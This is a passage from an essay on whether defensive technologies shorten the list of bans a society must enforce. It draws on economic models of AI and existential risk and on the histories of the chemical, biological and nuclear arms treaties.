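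Either way, the number of people a ban has to cover grows quickly. Inspectors could visit every organization that can afford a $100 million machine, but not everyone with a laptop. In the model above, a defense takes ten years. If Buterin's figure is right, a ban that begins with supercomputers would have to cover laptops for the last five of those years.

Buterin designed the soft pause for industrial hardware to avoid putting "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops" or forcing harsh measures on small countries. If defenses were not ready after five years, governments would have to choose between taking these steps and letting the ban fail. The pause therefore helps only with dangers that people can learn to defend against within a few years.

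### Enforcers that take on more work

An enforcer can also lengthen the list. Suppose a government builds a $500 million system to monitor DNA orders for dangerous germs. It would never have spent that much to stop people from engineering yeast that makes opioids. But once the system exists, searching for the yeast genes too might cost only $1 million, so the government adds them, and every later addition is just as cheap.

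How much the list of prohibitions grows depends partly on how selective the enforcer's tools are. A government could not use Buterin's universal weekly signatures to punish one company or stop one kind of computation. But software that searches DNA orders or footage from an active shield can be updated to look for something new. *Gaming the Future* requires agreement on criteria in advance, which would make it difficult to add prohibitions, including ones that a new danger made necessary.

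Kokotajlo thinks people cannot armor themselves against every threat and would choose between armor and policing case by case. This is sensible for any single threat, but it doesn't limit how many threats would be handled by policing.

Most international bodies are too weak to extend their powers very far. They can offer or withhold aid and access to markets, but they cannot use force against a state that defies them. Assadi argues that if they gained the ability to enforce their decisions directly, they would become a world government.

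### Strong defenses as a shelter for wrongdoing

Stronger defenses should take items off the list, but they can also make the remaining bans harder to enforce. Assadi asks how humanity could stop competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Besides world government and strong coordination between states, he considers a defensive advantage so strong that local authorities can ignore their rivals. The Andaman Islanders, hunter-gatherers in the Indian Ocean, may once have had such an advantage, because farming peoples could not reach them before ocean navigation improved.

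Assadi is interested in how communities might preserve ways of life that competition would otherwise destroy. But the same protection would cover a government that enslaved its own people or let a laboratory build a pandemic organism. If attacking effort is only a tenth as effective as defensive effort, an enforcer needs to put in ten times as much effort as its target for an even chance of success. Most of the world acting together could manage that against a small country, but probably not against a great power.

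Neighbors with good defenses might survive the organism even if they could not stop the laboratory, but nobody else's defenses would help the people the government had enslaved. The kind of defense people build therefore matters for d/acc. An air filter protects everyone in a building without keeping an inspector out, whereas a missile shield protects whoever controls it, whatever they are doing behind it.

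### Defenses that catch up and bans that expire

A ban can end once a defense is ready, but nobody knows in advance how long that will take. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this uncertainty for advanced AI. The regulator in the model wants to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below about 1 percent. It also promises that AI development will run no more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake.

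In Gan's scenario, the most advanced AI would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. Reducing the danger 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, 18 of development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. But if safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the halvings would take about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises.

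Gan finds that a company can do well by working only on safety at first, then starting AI development late and following its original schedule. Because computing power grows during the delay, the company can follow that schedule with a smaller share of its computers and use the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. These numbers rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, rather than measurements, so they are a more reliable guide to how much the productivity of safety research matters than to the size of the risk.

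Gan also distinguishes the danger of having a technology, which he calls state hazard, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which he calls step hazard. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Likewise, a ban on improving a dangerous technique leaves people exposed to the versions that already exist.

Legislators could keep the list short by giving every ban an expiry date, but they would have to guess how much progress defensive research will make by then. They could instead end a ban when defenders pass a test, such as containing a harmless stand-in for the banned germ. This is safer, but the ban becomes permanent if nobody ever passes.

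A common compromise is to let a ban lapse after a few years unless legislators renew it. Supporters must then win every renewal vote, so a ban that people still need can lapse. If such a ban has an 80 percent chance of passing each vote, it has only about a 51 percent chance of surviving three.

### Whether richer societies need fewer bans

Wealth might make the world safer even if it does not stop people from wanting to attack, because richer societies can afford to spend more on safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) presents the best-known model of this effect. Aschenbrenner also wrote the plan for American dominance in AI that Buterin rejects.

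The model concerns existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. Part of the argument does not depend on wealth. If danger depends only on how advanced technology is, moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous stage. A stage with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year carries a total risk of about 9.5 percent if it lasts 100 years, but 4.9 percent if it lasts 50. Staying there forever would make a catastrophe certain. But speed helps only if later stages are safe enough, and this part of the argument gives no reason to expect that.

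Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add policy. Let A be the most that a society could consume with its technology, and let x be the fraction that it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety. The yearly chance of catastrophe is

δ = k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant, α measures how quickly technology adds danger and β how quickly sacrifice removes it. The model assumes that β is greater than both α and 1. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and the society gives up nothing, the danger doubles. If the society keeps its consumption where it was, x falls to one half and the danger becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was.

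A planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety in order to maximize people's expected well-being, giving future well-being less weight than present well-being. While the society is poor, the planner gives up nothing, so the danger rises. As the society grows richer, people have more to lose and care less about extra consumption, so the planner gives up more and the danger falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

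In their simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe forever is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

These results depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which the model represents as γ. The simulation sets γ to 1.5. The society has a chance of lasting forever only if γ is above 1. If γ is 1, as in the logarithmic utility Drexler uses, the danger still falls, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. Drexler's point that some wants can be fully satisfied therefore matters even more here than in his own argument.

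*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same measure to work out when a planner would accept transformative AI. In the scenario where the risk of extinction rises with consumption, a planner whose measure is above 1 tolerates very little risk, no matter how fast AI would make the economy grow. So the kind of people who could survive in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model would be strict about dangerous technology.

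### Spending on defense or adding rules

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas imply that the society never stops tightening its safety policy. With the numbers in their simulation, the fraction x that it consumes eventually falls by about 1.2 percent a year, or by half every 58 years. Consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year because technology improves faster than x falls.

This sacrifice can be spending on services such as pandemic detection, or bans on risky ways of producing things. Spending on defenses lowers T and shortens the list, while relying on bans makes the list longer as the society gets richer. The two are interchangeable in the model, so it supports Buterin's hope that people will pay for defenses but not the idea that a rich world needs fewer rules. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulation, since growth helps partly by bringing forward the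 day when "regulation is severe".

Related models give some reason to expect more defenses. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. In the economist Charles Jones's version, growth is not harmful, but it draws inventors away from safety work. As societies become richer, they give safety a higher priority, which could shorten how long each ban has to last.

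The model has one planner and no rivals, which is a serious problem for the optimistic reading. An earlier draft was posted to a forum as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, and a commenter on it pointed out that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. A country that gave up half its potential consumption for safety might also worry about a neighbor that gave up nothing.

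A forum *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's work raises a different objection to the earlier version, which assumed that consumption creates the danger. Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks more plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version makes danger depend on technology, and its authors believe it withstands his criticism. But that version still assumes that giving up consumption can always reduce the danger fast enough, which would be false for a cheap weapon that no amount of spending could stop.

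Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster technology is disastrous because safety policy does not respond. Suppose safety measures reduce the danger in proportion to the square of elapsed time. Total risk then stays finite if technology grows with the square root of time, but if it grows with time to the power of 1.5, total risk has no limit and a catastrophe is certain. The list-length model has the same weakness when invention speeds up much more than protection.

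The effect of speed is less clear if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than having them, as in Bostrom's picture of drawing balls from an urn. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. They find no conflict between consumption and safety below that rate. A tenfold increase in the speed of invention could still push growth above it.

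### Chemical weapons and the Novichok amendment

Existing arms treaties are a better test of whether lists grow than models are. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a short central rule that members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons. The rule applies to any toxic chemical unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. It therefore covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

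The long part is an annex of three schedules, which determines what countries have to declare and what inspectors may check.

| Schedule | Main contents | Entries in 1997 | Entries since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons with few other uses, and their closest ingredients | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial uses | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | 17 | 17 |

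Of the original 43 entries, 15 were toxic chemicals and 28 were ingredients for making them. The count understates the annex's reach because one entry can cover a whole family of chemicals. The first entry, for example, covers the nerve agent sarin and thousands of related chemicals.

Nobody changed the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules for 22 years. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, the Soviet Union had developed Novichok during the Cold War, so the schedules were already decades out of date.

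The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, records in *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment on October 16, 2018. Russia made its own proposal, covering five groups of chemicals. According to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, the OPCW's Executive Council adopted the first proposal in January 2019 but voted down Russia's in February, after many delegations questioned whether the fifth group belonged in Schedule 1. In April, CBW Events reports, Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both to the full conference of members.

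Russia changed its position after the other members accepted a revised version of its proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on November 27, 2019, according to CBW Events. The changes added five families of chemicals, the first additions since the treaty came into force, according to Chemistry World. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives June 7, 2020, as the date the changes took effect, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

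Using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, so the amendment changed only how the agents are monitored. Costanzi Research explains that listing them made them subject to the treaty's declaration and verification requirements, which are especially strict for Schedule 1. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out the resulting duties. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), which describes the agreement as an important act of cooperation at a time when members were openly accusing one another of breaking the treaty.

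The new entries soon proved too narrow. In August 2020, about ten weeks after they took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled two of the new entries but was not on the schedules. The general rule still covered it, which suggests that a broad prohibition is more durable than a list of particular techniques.

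The schedules have grown slowly, by four entries in 29 years, though members have never removed an entry. By July 2023, members had destroyed all of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. The treaty has been less successful against a member determined to cheat. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators found that it used sarin in 2017. Members can demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of a suspected cheater, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

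### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no list of banned agents and no inspectors. Its main rule forbids members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then broke it with a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. In 1992, President Yeltsin made the first official admission that the military was responsible.

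Checking compliance is difficult partly because the same fermentation tanks can make vaccines or weapons. Germs are also harder to count than missiles, because a laboratory can destroy them before an inspection and grow them again from a small sample within days. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a system of declarations and visits. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose American biodefense work and commercial secrets.

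Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have voluntarily exchanged information each year since 1987, but for most of that time fewer than half took part. The treaty's support unit started in 2006 with three staff members, whereas the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500. In 2022, members of the convention set up a working group whose tasks include verification.

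A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories, and the council rejected its request for an investigation. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post about AI 2027, Noah Weinberger argued that the same veto makes a binding global treaty on advanced AI unlikely.

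The Biological Weapons Convention has kept both its list of prohibitions and its monitoring close to the minimum. The Soviet weapons program survived under it for almost two decades, so a short list is not evidence that a prohibition works.

### Nuclear weapons and wider inspections

The ban on nuclear weapons, for example, has lasted because no country has a reliable defense against a large nuclear attack, even eight decades after Hiroshima. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognizes five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Its members agreed to it for 25 years, then extended it indefinitely in 1995.

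The treaty's text has never changed, but the inspections have become much broader. At first, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked nuclear material that countries had declared. Iraq exploited this by running a secret weapons program while inspectors visited its declared facilities, some of which were on the same site as the secret work. Inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

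In 1997, the IAEA responded with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of certain equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples to look for traces of secret work. Each country decides whether to join, and more than 140 have, but a country that wants to hide something can refuse.

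The controls have also widened because the technology has become cheaper. Early American uranium enrichment plants were vast and used enormous amounts of electricity, whereas a centrifuge plant can fit inside a mountain. By the early 2000s, a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls had begun as promises between governments, but in 2004 the Security Council required every country to pass laws against individuals and groups that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

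In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees also led some allies not to build their own. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

The IAEA cannot force a country to comply. Assadi describes its main leverage as the ability to withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks weapons. Stronger enforcement has to come from states. In June 2025, the agency's board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the inspectors, who could then no longer verify the location of about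 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.
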